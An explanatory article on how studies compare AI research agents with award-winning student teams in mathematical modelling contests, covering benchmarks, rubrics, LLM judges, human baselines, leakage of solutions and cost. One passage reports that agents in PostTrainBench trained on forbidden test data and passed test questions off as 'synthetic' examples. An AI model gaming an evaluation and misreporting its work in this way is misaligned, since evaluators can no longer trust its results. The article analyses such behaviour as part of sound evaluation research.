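# Comparing AI research agents with award-winning human teams on open-ended modelling problems

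## Modelling contests and the parts of an evaluation

Mathematical modelling means describing a real situation in mathematical terms, working out what follows, and using the result to explain, predict or advise. In a modelling contest, a small team of university students receives a practical question with no single correct answer, such as how best to supply a colony on the Moon, and has a few days to write a paper that answers it. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have given the same kind of question to AI research agents, which are language models running inside a program that lets them plan, run code, read files and write a report with little or no human help. The researchers compare the agents' reports with prize-winning papers by student teams, and in at least one case they have concluded that the agent did better.

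### One problem from start to finish

One of the 2024 problems in the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) was based on the 2023 Wimbledon final, in which Carlos Alcaraz beat Novak Djokovic in five sets. The contest is run by the Consortium for Mathematics and Its Applications (COMAP), an American non-profit organisation. COMAP's *Momentum in Tennis* (2024) describes how Djokovic won the first set 6–1, Alcaraz won the second on a tie-break and the third 6–1, Djokovic won the fourth 6–3, and Alcaraz won the fifth 6–4. People often attribute such swings to "momentum". COMAP's *Problem C* (2024) gave teams point-by-point data and required them to model the flow of play, showing which player was performing better at a given moment and by how much. Teams then had to use the model to assess a sceptical coach's view that swings and runs of success are random.

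COMAP did not prescribe a way to measure momentum, so each team has to devise one. One simple route, plainer than a prize-winning paper would take, starts from the assumption that the server wins 65% of points, whoever is serving. Let *x*ₜ be 1 if Djokovic wins point *t* and 0 if he loses it, and let *p*ₜ be his chance of winning it on the strength of the serve alone: 0.65 when he serves, 0.35 when he receives. The team can then keep a running index of form:

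*M*ₜ = 0.9 *M*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *p*ₜ)

A point that Djokovic wins on his own serve adds 0.35, because he was likely to win it, while a point he wins on Alcaraz's serve adds 0.65. Each new point reduces the weight of earlier points by a tenth.

A graph of *M* will show long swings, and it is tempting to stop there and call them momentum. But the graph would show swings even if the coach were right. When every point is independent of the last, *M* still wanders around zero with a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / (1 − 0.9²)), or about 1.1, which is roughly what three straight points on serve would add. A better test is whether *M* just before a point helps to predict who wins it, once the serve is accounted for:

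log [P(*x*ₜ = 1) / P(*x*ₜ = 0)] = *a* + *b* *s*ₜ + *c* *M*ₜ₋₁

Here *s*ₜ is 1 when Djokovic serves and 0 otherwise, and the team estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. The coach's view is that *c* = 0. A positive *c* suggests momentum, but it can also be an artefact. If the team pools many matches and uses the same *a* for every player, stronger players will tend to have a high *M* and also win more of the points that follow, so *c* will be positive even if no point influences the next. Before giving advice, a careful team therefore lets *a* vary between players and matches, tries other values for the 65% and the 0.9, and reports whether its conclusion still holds. If *c* stays near zero, the coach has no reason to change tactics just because a player has lost three games in a row.

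Another team might count runs of won points and compare them with runs in simulated matches, or assume that each player moves between hidden "hot" and "cold" states. These models are also defensible, but they may lead to different conclusions, and human teams disagree in their papers on this problem.

That is why exact-answer marking, the usual method for testing language models on mathematics, does not work here. *MM-Agent* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with the equations *x* + 2*y* = 10 and *x* + *y* = 6. A program can check the answer, *x* = 2 and *y* = 4, because the question already fixes the variables and the relations between them. In modelling, the solver has to choose these. An answer key that read "momentum exists" would give full marks to a lucky guess and none to a careful report that defined momentum more strictly and reached a different conclusion.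 A grader can still check a report's arithmetic, or whether a proposed plan keeps to the limits stated in the problem, but would learn little from this about whether the assumptions were reasonable.

### The contests and their awards

The MCM began in 1985 with two problems and drew 70 to 90 teams in each of its first several years, according to COMAP's *MCM ICM InfoSession 1 2026* (2026). The Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM) followed in 1999 with 40 teams. The two contests now run over the same weekend under the same rules. The MCM's three problems cover continuous mathematics (A), discrete mathematics (B) and data (C), and the ICM's three cover networks or operations research (D), sustainability (E) and policy (F). COMAP's *2026 MCM/ICM Results Are In* (2026) reports 32,213 teams and 93,977 students from 28 countries and regions, up from 27,456 teams the year before. Problem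 C drew 13,185 teams.

A team has up to three students, all from one institution, and picks one problem. In 2026 the contest ran for 99 hours, from Thursday afternoon to Monday evening. COMAP's *Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions* lets teams use any "inanimate" source, including books, websites, data and software, but no help from people outside the team. The paper may not exceed 25 pages, including appendices and code. Teams may use language models, so a recent student paper may not be the work of students alone. A team that uses one must name it, state what it was used for and append a report on its use, which does not count towards the 25 pages. COMAP advises caution about relying on such tools to choose a mathematical model, write code or draw conclusions.

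Benchmark builders also draw on two large Chinese contests, the China Undergraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling (CUMCM) and a separate contest for postgraduates. Like COMAP's contests, both give small teams a few days to produce a written paper, but they award numbered prizes (first, second and so on) instead of named tiers.

Those tiers matter because "award-winning" can refer to any of several tiers. The table sums the 2026 results for four of the six problems, taken from COMAP's *2026 MCM Problem B Results*, *2026 ICM Problem D Results*, *2026 ICM Problem E Results* and *2026 ICM Problem F Results*.

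| Designation | What it means, in brief | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding Winner | Best of the papers in the final round | 16 | 0.15% |
| Finalist | Exemplary; reached the final round | 210 | 2.0% |
| Meritorious Winner | Excellent in many aspects; meets all requirements | 686 | 6.6% |
| Honorable Mention | Above-average effort on all requirements | 2,396 | 22.9% |
| Successful Participant | A real attempt, with gaps or weaknesses | 6,983 | 66.8% |
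| Unsuccessful, disqualified or not judged | | 163 | 1.6% |

COMAP named 41 Outstanding papers across all six problems, about one in 790. Nearly a third of the teams in the table received an Honorable Mention or better. A comparison with "award-winning" papers could therefore set an agent against only the Outstanding papers or against those of nearly the top third of teams.

### How official judges read a paper

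COMAP describes the three rounds of judging to its volunteers in *MCM/ICM Judging in three rounds*. Before the first round, triage, the head judge for each problem explains what to expect and may go through sample papers. In triage, every paper gets at least two reads, and judges sort the papers into batches. Judges then screen the papers whose standing is still unclear. In the final round, experienced judges from mathematics and the problem's discipline look for Finalist and Outstanding papers. According to the triage judges' *Frequently Asked Questions*, triage judges may not grade a problem on which they advise a team.

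Judges must read quickly, at least early on. In 2025 the MCM had 21,092 teams and a little over 300 judges. If the judges shared the work equally, reading every paper twice would mean about 140 reads each. This helps to explain why the one-page summary at the front is important. COMAP's *MCM/ICM Frequently Asked Questions* warns that judges are unlikely to read much beyond a badly constructed summary, and the contest rules say that the summary's quality often separates winning papers from the rest.

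The published criteria concern the written argument. Judges look for a concise, well-organised paper that restates the problem where useful, sets out its variables and assumptions, and justifies the choice of model. They also look for an account of how the team could test the model, including error analysis and sensitivity (how far the result moves when an input changes), and a frank discussion of strengths and weaknesses. No criterion requires a particular result. COMAP also tells teams not to send programs because judges do not use them, so nobody in the official process reruns the code. A top award is therefore good evidence that experienced readers found a paper convincing, but weaker evidence that its numbers are right.

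Judges award a designation rather than a mark. There is no pass score, and partial solutions are acceptable. COMAP acknowledges in its *MCM/ICM Feedback Pilot Program* (2026) that the designation has been the only official outcome for many teams; in 2026 it chose about 35% of teams at random to receive feedback based on the judges' input. More information is public about the best papers. Campbell (2024) published summaries of the Outstanding tennis papers with a judges' commentary in *UMAP Journal 45.4 Winter 2024 Edition*, and COMAP's online library offers its members eleven student papers on the problem. Researchers can get human papers and grading criteria from this material, but they have to produce numerical scores themselves.

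### From a problem to a claim about humans

Five benchmarks, or sets of test problems with a method of scoring, supply most of the evidence. Liu and colleagues built MM-Bench from 111 MCM and ICM problems from 2000 to 2025. *ModelingAgent* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents ModelingBench, which has 68 problems from COMAP's contests for school pupils and undergraduates and expressly allows for several valid solutions to each. A third benchmark uses problems from China's postgraduate contest. MathModeling-Bench also tests agents on modelling problems, and TB-MathModel has agents solve such problems from start to finish.

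Every benchmark comparison has the same parts, in this order: the problem, the agent's report, the human paper, the rubric, the judge, the score and the claim. The researchers take a problem from a past contest, with its data if it has any, and give it to the agent. The agent consists of a backbone, which is a language model, and a harness, which is the software that supplies the backbone with tools, instructions and memory. In MM-Agent, which Liu and colleagues tested on MM-Bench, the backbone was GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. The harness divided the work into analysing the problem, building the model, computing and writing up, and gave the backbone a library of about 98 modelling methods to choose from. Putting a newer backbone into the same harness creates a different agent, and the old score is weak evidence of how well it would perform. Researchers usually also run competing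 systems, called baseline agents, on the same problems to show how much the new agent improves on them.

Researchers then compare the agent's report with a human reference, which may be a set of student papers or only a set of scores for such papers. To judge both by the same standard, they write a rubric that lists the criteria for a good report, with their scales and weights. Liu and colleagues adapted their rubric from official contest criteria and scored four dimensions, from problem analysis to the treatment of bias in the results.

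Human experts can apply the rubric, but long technical reports take time to read, and much of the scoring in this field is done by an LLM judge, a language model that reads a report and scores it against the rubric. Qian and colleagues imitated a panel by giving several language models different roles, including a mathematics expert and a data expert. In such a study, a student paper's award came from people who compared it with thousands of rival papers on the same problem, while its benchmark score comes from language models using different criteria. An Outstanding paper therefore may not score highly on the benchmark.

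The headline result is the average of these scores over criteria and problems. Liu and colleagues report that MM-Agent with GPT-4o did 11.88% better than human expert solutions, in 15 minutes and for $0.88 per problem. In the same year, using problems from many of the same contests, Qian and colleagues found that their own agent was still around 10% behind award-winning human solutions. The agents, selection of problems, rubrics and judging arrangements all differed, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But readers who saw only one of the results would reach opposite conclusions about whether agents had overtaken the students, depending on which one they saw.

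## The problems set and the risk of leaked solutions

The problems may explain part of the disagreement between those two results. Researchers seldom give an agent exactly what the students received. They use only some of the contest problems, convert files and sometimes rewrite the question, and most of these changes make the task easier. The agent's language model may also have been trained on the winning papers, whereas the students worked on the problem before anyone had published a solution.

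The other three benchmarks date from 2026. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 problems from China's postgraduate contest. *ReasModel* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds MathModeling-Bench from CUMCM problems. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TB-MathModel, which runs agents in a closed computing environment.

| Benchmark | Problems | Contests and years | What the agent receives |
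|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Bench | 111, of which 32 tested | MCM and ICM, 2000–2025 (tested: 2021–2025) | Five text fields extracted from the statement, and any data |
| ModelingBench | 68 | COMAP's school and undergraduate contests, 2000–2025 | The statement, sometimes simplified, and web access |
| Postgraduate set | 97 | China's postgraduate contest, recent years | Converted text and a fixed list of subtasks |
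| MathModeling-Bench | 46 | CUMCM, 2011–2025 | The original statement and attachments |
| TB-MathModel | 18 | CUMCM and MCM, 2023–2025 | The original statement, figures and attachments, and a template for the answer |

### What the preparation takes away

MM-Bench changes the problem statements only lightly. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each statement into five fields (the background, the requirements, the location of the data, a description of the data and the meaning of each variable) and corrected the results by hand. For the tennis problem, the agent therefore receives the request for a model separately from the story of the match. This saves the agent some reading, but it still has to decide how to divide the work. MM-Agent divided the tennis problem into four tasks: measuring momentum, distinguishing it from chance, predicting swings, and checking whether the model works elsewhere.

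Qian and colleagues screened their problems more heavily. They began with over 100 and asked GPT-4o to grade each one A, B or C on how easily a solver could get the data, how obvious it was which known mathematical models to use, and how clear the images were. They then reviewed the problems by hand and kept 68, of which 44 came from the MCM and ICM and 22 from COMAP's contests for school pupils. They left out problems that require physical actions, such as measuring distances on a map, and problems whose images do not convert clearly into text.

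Qian and colleagues' handling of the C grades matters most for a comparison with humans. They either discarded problems with a C on any count or made them simpler and more "LLM-friendly". A C for modelling difficulty meant that GPT-4o had identified no established model to adapt. Student teams have to invent the most on such problems, so this step probably removed some of the hardest modelling. Where a question was simplified, the prize-winning paper still answers the original version.

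The postgraduate set gives the agent the most help. Liu, Huang and colleagues converted each PDF into LaTeX, a typesetting format that keeps equations as text, and corrected the result by hand. This spares the agent little more than reading page layouts. They changed the problems more by having a language model divide each one into subtasks, which experts then revised. Every agent received the same subtasks in the same order.

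One of their examples concerns tracking manoeuvring targets by radar. The data are distances and angles from one or more radars, taken at different times. The first subtask tells the solver to convert these into common coordinates, carry the measurement errors through the conversion, reconcile the timestamps and mark outliers. The other three cover estimating each target's motion, matching observations to targets, and predicting where the targets will go. The agent's instructions therefore include the need to carry the errors through, which a student team has to work out for itself. A team that overlooks this will get unreliable results in every later step.

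The grading criteria come from the same subtasks. One is whether the solver recognised the need to convert the measurements and quantify their uncertainty, so an agent can earn credit by restating what it was told. Fixed subtasks are sensible for comparing backbones, because every backbone gets the same help. But they inflate the agents' scores in a comparison with humans, especially for identifying and formulating the problem, where the study found the models strongest.

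Ren and colleagues stay closest to what students receive. Their agent gets the original Word or PDF file and any attachments the organisers supplied. Of the 46 problems, 34 have attachments, including spreadsheets, images and video. Wu and colleagues also keep the original wording, and they add figures cropped from the official PDFs because six of the tasks depend on them. But their agent fills in one data file instead of writing a paper, and the benchmark scores only numbers that answer the final question. The file's template names the fields, which shows the agent what kinds of quantity to compute. The agent has four hours, whereas an MCM team has 99.

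### Similar scores on old and new problems

Benchmark builders like past contests because so much material about them is public, but that material can also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Wu and colleagues gathered 99 Outstanding papers for their 18 problems. Ren and colleagues derived the 282 rubric requirements in MathModeling-Bench from official criteria, which are also public. They hide the rubric from the agent during a run because it may disclose expected analyses and numerical checks, but the official criteria may already be in the model's training data.

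Liu and colleagues tested for this risk in MM-Bench by scoring the 2025 problems separately from those of 2021–2024, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could not have been trained on solutions to a contest held in early 2025. An agent that was reproducing old solutions should do worse on the new problems. Since the scores were similar, they concluded that MM-Agent was doing genuine modelling.

The idea is sound, but the test used few problems. Liu and colleagues do not say how many came from 2025. The two contests normally set six a year, so the most likely split is six problems from 2025 and 26 from other years. The published averages for 2025 fit this split, because 36 of the 44 are multiples of one-twelfth, as they would be if each were the average of six reports marked to the nearest half-point.

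If *s* is the standard deviation of an agent's scores from one problem to the next, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

*s* √(1/26 + 1/6) ≈ 0.45 *s*

The test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level if that difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.27 *s*. A plausible value for *s* is 0.5, because Liu, Huang and colleagues found that scores under much the same rubric cluster between about 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10. The test could then reliably detect a drop of about 0.6 points, but not a much smaller one.

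With DeepSeek-R1, MM-Agent averaged 8.85 on the older problems and 8.92 on the new ones. With GPT-4o, its average probably fell by only 0.09, from 8.47 to 8.38. The printed average for the older problems is 8.85, but the four component scores average 8.47, so 8.85 is probably a misprint. On the corrected figure, the GPT-4o agent led the human papers by 0.56 on the older problems. Even if leakage had accounted for that entire lead, the test would have had about a three-in-ten chance of missing it.

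Six problems are also too few to even out differences in difficulty. On TB-MathModel, which has six problems from each year, GPT-6 Astra averages 58%, 75% and 61% for 2023, 2024 and 2025. All of these problems were public before the model's release, so the swings are probably due more to differences between the problems than to what was in the model's training data.

Even with more problems, the rubric might not register a memorised solution. The award-winning papers scored 7.91 on the older problems and 8.02 on the 2025 ones, below MM-Agent on both sets. An agent that perfectly reproduced a memorised winning paper would presumably also have scored about 7.9, so recitation would have lowered MM-Agent's score on the old problems. Remembering only which model the winners used or what they concluded might not have changed the score much either, because the rubric rewards clear analysis and justified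 assumptions rather than a particular finding. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a report that scored at least 8.5 on every dimension of this kind of rubric although its code did not run, and graders who miss that are unlikely to notice where a solution came from.

The similar scores are therefore weak evidence against memorisation. The 2025 scores alone are more useful because neither model could have seen the solutions, but they cover only about six problems. Ren and colleagues reran the same 32 problems in 2026 with GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose training data could have included solutions to the 2025 problems too. Liu and colleagues had warned that they could not vouch for future models, and had recommended adding new problems regularly.

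### Looking up the answer

An agent with a browser can find published solutions it has not memorised. Qian and colleagues let their agent search the web, download files and extract the text of pages, which is reasonable because contestants may use computers to look for information. However, the agent may find material that contestants could not. One ModelingBench problem, from 2017, asks for a plan to manage the Zambezi River. Students who searched during the contest could find data on the river, but an agent that searches in 2025 can also find prize-winning papers on the problem, unless someone blocks the relevant sites.

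Qian and colleagues' agent also has a critic that scores drafts and sends them back for revision. They based its criteria on the official judges' commentaries for the problems. These criteria are general, such as mathematical rigour and practical feasibility, so they probably reveal little about any particular solution. Still, students in a contest can read commentaries only on earlier problems.

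Instructions alone do not keep agents away from test material. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to improve another language model by further training and were forbidden to use the test data. The researchers flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Most commonly, an agent downloaded the test set and trained on it. Some agents put test questions into scripts and presented them as "synthetic" examples. In one long session, an agent broke a different rule, probably because the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

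Wu and colleagues tell agents not to cheat by using online solutions, and they also disable the internet. The software is already installed, and the only outside connection is to the language model. Agents therefore cannot browse during the run, but the model may have learned solutions in training. The problems date from 2023 to 2025, and the two highest-scoring agents use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in 2026. Each task file contains a canary, a distinctive marker that helps developers keep the file out of future training data. The canary protects only the benchmark's own files, and the student papers were already in circulation.

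### Tests for copied and memorised solutions

Researchers can check for copying from the web by searching the agent's logs. *Agent2World* (2025), which concerns agents that write formal models of simulated environments, describes one such check. For each task, the researchers searched all the text the agent had retrieved for any run of ten words or symbols that also appeared in the reference solution. They found none in 32 tasks from one benchmark or in 18 from another. The method would need adapting for contest reports, because student papers and web pages both quote the official problem statement and would share many such runs even if the agent had never found a solution. The check would also miss a web page that paraphrased a winning paper.

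Exposure in training is harder to detect. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised a model's scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. It also describes how later stages of training can erase the statistical traces that detection methods rely on. A model may therefore have benefited from training on a winning paper even if it cannot recite it.

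A more promising approach is to check whether agents repeat mistakes in the published papers. TB-MathModel happens to include such a case. A 2024 CUMCM problem about a dragon dance performed with a chain of linked benches ends by asking how fast the head can move if no handle may exceed 2 metres per second. The Outstanding paper that Wu and colleagues first used as their reference gave 1.406 metres per second, but at that speed one handle would reach about 2.26. The paper missed this peak because it sampled the motion only at whole seconds. The agents gave the correct answer, 1.246. They had evidently not copied that paper, although they could have learned the right answer from another.

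The tennis problem offers a second check for leakage. Ten of the 11 Outstanding papers in TB-MathModel found support for momentum, and an agent scores 90.9% on the task if it agrees with them and 9.1% if it does not. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each averaged 36.4% over three runs, which is consistent with one run agreeing with the majority and two disagreeing. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 9.1%, so none of their runs reached the majority conclusion. These models therefore did not reliably repeat the winning papers' conclusion, whatever they had absorbed from those papers.

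These are two problems out of 18, but researchers could create more cases like them. They could change a contest's data so that the published answer becomes wrong, then check whether the agent still gives it. This would test only for memorisation. No student paper would answer the altered question, so the comparison with humans would still have to use the original problem.

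## Who the human experts are

The "human experts" in these studies are mostly students. Some wrote contest papers that the researchers compare with the agents' reports, while others only graded the agents' work.

| Study | Human experts | Share of entrants who qualify | Human papers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Agent | Authors of papers with an Honorable Mention or above | About 32% | Number not stated |
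| ModelingAgent | Authors of "award-winning" reports | 0.13% to 32%, depending on the award | Number not stated |
| TB-MathModel | Authors of Outstanding papers | About 0.13% in the MCM and ICM | 99, of which 94 were usable |
| Postgraduate-contest study | Three medal-winning students, as graders | – | None in the main results |

The percentages come from COMAP's 2026 results for the undergraduate contests.

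### From one team in three to one in 790

Liu and colleagues compared MM-Agent with papers that had earned an Honorable Mention or better. Of all papers that qualify, about 70% have an Honorable Mention, the lowest tier, and only about 1 in 250 is Outstanding.

The researchers may not have chosen papers at random, though. COMAP's *MCM/ICM 2026 Winners and Results* (2026) offers unabridged versions of all the year's Outstanding papers, whereas papers from lower tiers are probably harder to find. A sample of the easiest papers to get would therefore come from much stronger teams than the threshold suggests. Liu and colleagues do not report how they found their papers, how many they scored per problem or how many came from each tier. Their four human averages for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth, which would fit one paper for each of six problems, but other numbers of papers would fit too.

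Descriptions of the awards can also mislead. Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Teams Have Strong Showing at Annual Math Modeling Contest* (2025) equates an Honorable Mention with the top 23% of submissions, but 23% is probably the share that received that award alone. In 2026, about 32% of submissions received an Honorable Mention or higher.

Qian and colleagues label their human reference "Top Human Report (Award Winning)". The example they print won the highest award, but they do not say whether the others did, or how many there were. They probably did not use one report for each of their 68 problems. Of the agents' 21 average marks for structure, 19 are values that 68 reports marked in steps of five points could produce, but the human average, 96.30, is not. Twenty-four of the problems come from contests for school pupils (the 22 mentioned earlier and two from an international challenge),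 so some of the human experts are teenagers if the human set covers those problems. Awards in these contests can also be less selective. In COMAP's *2025 HiMCM Problem A Results*, which also has totals for the whole high-school contest, 47% of teams earned an Honorable Mention or better.

Wu and colleagues document their human papers best. They started with all 99 Outstanding papers available to them, between one and 18 per problem, with a median of four. They excluded five for reasons such as giving the result only in a figure or giving no numerical estimate. An agent's score on a problem is its average closeness to the remaining papers.

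However, Wu and colleagues report no score for the human papers on the same scale, so the agents' percentages are hard to interpret. On the tennis problem, ten of the 11 winning papers found support for momentum. Each of those ten would match nine of the other ten papers, and the dissenting paper would match none, so the 11 winners would average 82%, not 100%, if scored against one another. GPT-6 Astra's overall 64.6% therefore does not mean that it reached 65% of the human level. Scoring each winning paper against the others would give a human score for every problem with at least two papers.

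Liu, Huang and colleagues use the phrase "LLMs vs. Human Experts" in the title of their study of the postgraduate contest, but their main results include no human papers. The experts are two doctoral candidates and one master's student in mathematics, all with modelling medals, who marked the language models' reports. The researchers used these marks to check the automatic scores. They also mention that only about 1.0–1.5% of participants win gold medals, which indicates how hard the contest is but not how a gold-medal paper would score.

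So when they call the models "near-expert" at understanding problems, they are comparing them with full marks on the ten-point scale. Full marks are a poor substitute for a human paper. Prize-winning papers averaged about 8 out of 10 in MM-Agent's evaluation and 85 out of 100 in ModelingAgent's, so a gold-medal paper would probably lose marks here too. The study is good evidence that the models failed many of the criteria for code and validation, but it doesn't measure how far the models were behind the students.

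### One score against four references

"Better than human experts" could mean better than an average entrant's paper, a typical prize-winner's paper, the best available paper on the problem, or a professional modeller's work. The same score can put an agent ahead of some of these and behind others.

On the 2025 problems, MM-Agent with GPT-4o scored 8.38 and the human papers scored 8.02. If all entrants' scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rubric ranked papers as the contest's judges did, the top 32% of entrants would average 1.12 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.13% would average 3.3. The best of about 5,400 entrants, the average number per problem in 2026, would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

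If the human papers were typical of everything from an Honorable Mention upwards, the average entrant would score 8.02 − 1.12 × 0.5 = 7.46. If they were all Outstanding papers, the average entrant would score only 8.02 − 3.3 × 0.5 = 6.37. The agent's lead then depends on both the reference and the unreported choice of papers:

| Reference | Agent's lead if the papers were typical of Honorable Mention or above | Agent's lead if the papers were all Outstanding |
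|---|---|---|
| Average entrant | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Typical prize-winner (Honorable Mention or above) | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Best paper on the problem | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Professional modeller | Unknown | Unknown |

On one reading the agent is well behind the best student paper, and on the other it is slightly ahead. The assumptions are rough, and the assumption that the rubric ranks papers as the judges do is probably wrong. If it is, the student reference papers will score closer together than the table suggests. The researchers' choice of papers would then matter less, but a high score would also be weaker evidence that a report would do well in the contest.

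None of the studies includes a score for a professional. Professionals may have weeks for a project, access to the client, and colleagues who check their work. Even the best student papers can contain mistakes that such a check should catch. Besides the dragon-dance error, Wu and colleagues found a winning paper on crop planting whose constraints could not all be satisfied with the official data, and they replaced its answer with an optimum they computed themselves. But a professional might do badly under a contest rubric, for instance by not restating a problem that the client already knows.

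### Four days against 15 minutes

In 2025, teams of up to three students had 96 hours to work, according to BNBU, a university in China that entered 190 teams. Each team could submit one paper of at most 25 pages. MM-Agent with GPT-4o took 906 seconds per problem, including the time it spent revising its models in response to criticism from GPT-4o and repairing code that failed to run. Qian and colleagues' agent produces several candidate solutions at a time, drops the lowest-scoring ones and refines the rest.

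Whether these differences are unfair depends on the claim. The deadline and the lack of sleep belong in the comparison if the claim is that an agent writes a better report than students manage in four days. To show that agents are better at modelling than people, researchers would also need to see what people can do with more time, because the deadline is a handicap. More time might not help an agent as much. When Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting, its score fell from 59.8% to 48.1%.

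The page limit matters for either claim. A team that has filled its 25 pages must cut something to add a sensitivity analysis, while an agent without a limit can add one without cutting anything, which gives it an advantage under a rubric that rewards coverage.

Repeated drafts are a smaller problem, because students revise their work too. It would be more serious if an agent wrote 20 complete reports and entered the one a judge liked best, an advantage no team has. In these studies, selection mostly favours the humans, because prize-winning papers are the best of thousands of entries, whereas an agent's average includes its weak reports. This makes an agent's lead over prize-winners more impressive and a small deficit less damaging.

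The comparison favours the agents because the students wrote for the contest's judges and had never seen the benchmark's rubric. Liu and colleagues gave MM-Agent a report outline with separate sections for assumptions and their justification, and their rubric gives credit for both. Some of the agent's lead may come from this fit rather than from better modelling.

Running time and price matter for a claim about cost, but the headline figures for MM-Agent need correcting first. Liu and colleagues present a running time of 15 minutes and a cost of $0.88 alongside a lead of 11.88% over the human papers, which comes from dividing 8.85 by 7.91. As noted earlier, 8.85 is probably a misprint for the GPT-4o agent's score of 8.47, which would make the lead about 7%. The agent that did score 8.85 used DeepSeek-R1. It cost less ($0.56) but took just over two hours (7,529 seconds).

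Neither running time can be compared directly with the students' four days. Students gain nothing by finishing early, so the deadline doesn't show how long they need to reach a given standard. A fair test of speed would measure how good a student paper is after two hours, or how long a team needs to match the agent's score.

The cost of using a report includes checking it as well as producing it. Suppose three students each work 40 hours on a paper and we value their time at $15 an hour. Their paper costs $1,800, about 2,000 times as much as the agent's report. If a specialist must then spend eight hours at $50 an hour checking each report before anyone acts on its advice, the totals become $2,200 and about $401, and the human paper costs about five and a half times as much. The gap narrows further if the agent's report takes longer to check because its code does not run or its data are invented.

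Agents are still cheap to run. In Wu and colleagues' tests, each problem cost from about $0.14 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to about $15 with Claude Fable 5.1. Even $15 is small beside the cost of the students' time or the specialist's check. These prices exclude the work of building the agent and preparing the problems, which matters a lot if the agent solves only 32 problems but little if many people use it.

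### What a human baseline should report

AI evaluations often leave out details about the people being compared with the models, and those details can change the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of participants. The researchers then put 960 such questions to 153 people under several viewing conditions. Thirteen of 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

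Looking at a picture is much simpler than writing a contest paper, so the size of this effect does not carry over, but the lesson about conditions does. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items and scoring, and reporting the conditions, the number of participants per item and how much participants agreed. They treat even their most favourable condition as a standard reference, not a ceiling on human ability, because participants could not zoom in. The same caution applies to contest papers, which teams write in only four days.

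*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, has similar requirements. Developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

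Liu and colleagues state the qualification for the human papers, an Honorable Mention or above, but not how many papers they used or how they chose them. Qian and colleagues give a vaguer qualification and omit the same details. Wu and colleagues state the number of papers, the award and their reasons for leaving papers out, but they give no human score.

Contests make better sampling possible because every paper already has an award from experienced judges. For each problem, researchers could draw the same number of papers from each award tier, including Successful Participant, which covers about two-thirds of entrants. If graders scored these papers without knowing the awards, researchers could report where an agent falls among the tiers and whether the rubric separates the tiers. COMAP or the teams would need to supply the papers from the lower tiers. Researchers should also include papers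 from years before students could use language models.

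## The agents and the baselines adapted to compete with them

Beating a baseline agent proves little if that agent was unsuited to the task. Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier agent for modelling problems when they built MM-Agent, so they adapted three agents from data science and machine-learning research as baselines. When Ren and colleagues tested ReasModel in 2026, the strongest system they compared it with was a language model used on its own, without an agent framework.

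### How MM-Agent gets from problem to report

MM-Agent sends a long series of prompts to one language model and stores the answers. It first has the language model analyse the problem's aims and hidden assumptions, criticise that analysis and improve it. It then divides the problem into subtasks and works out which depend on which. In the tennis problem, every other subtask needs the measure of momentum, so the agent builds that first. It keeps each subtask's model, code and results for later subtasks to use.

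For each subtask, the agent searches its library of modelling methods. These sit in a tree with five broad domains, such as optimisation and prediction, and 17 subdomains. Each entry describes a method, its core idea and its typical uses. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how alike they are, compares the subtask with each entry and with the entry's subdomain. The method's score is

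score = *ω* × (similarity to the method) + (1 − *ω*) × (similarity to its subdomain)

If *ω* is 0.5, a method with a similarity of 0.65 in a subdomain with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.425. A method with a similarity of 0.6 in a subdomain with a similarity of 0.4 ranks higher, with a score of 0.5. Including the subdomain makes a method less likely to rank first through a chance likeness in wording, but the score does not measure whether the method's assumptions hold for the data. Liu and colleagues do not report *ω*, how many methods the agent retrieves or how many rounds of revision follow.

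The model then drafts equations, criticises them for rigour, novelty and practical use, and revises them. On the tennis problem it first proposed a hidden Markov model, in which play moves between states that nobody observes directly. The critique was that this oversimplified momentum, so the agent moved towards a regime-switching model. The two kinds of model are closely related, so the change may have been smaller than it sounds.

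Next, the agent writes Python code and runs it. If the code fails, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. One tennis program, for example, failed because it looked for a file that did not exist. The retries stop once the code runs, even if the result is wrong. For policy problems, the agent skips the code and writes its recommendations directly.

Finally, the agent writes up the stored results following a fixed outline. The tennis report that Liu and colleagues include as an example is 34 pages long, nine more than COMAP allows a student team.

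### ModelingAgent and ReasModel

Qian and colleagues' ModelingAgent splits the work between four roles, all played by the same language model. One proposes ideas, one searches for data, one builds and runs the mathematical model, and one writes the report. The search for data is the main difference from MM-Agent, which relies on the data supplied with the problem. If ModelingAgent cannot find the data a model needs, it may have to change the model. Its critic has separate criteria for the ideas, equations, data and code.

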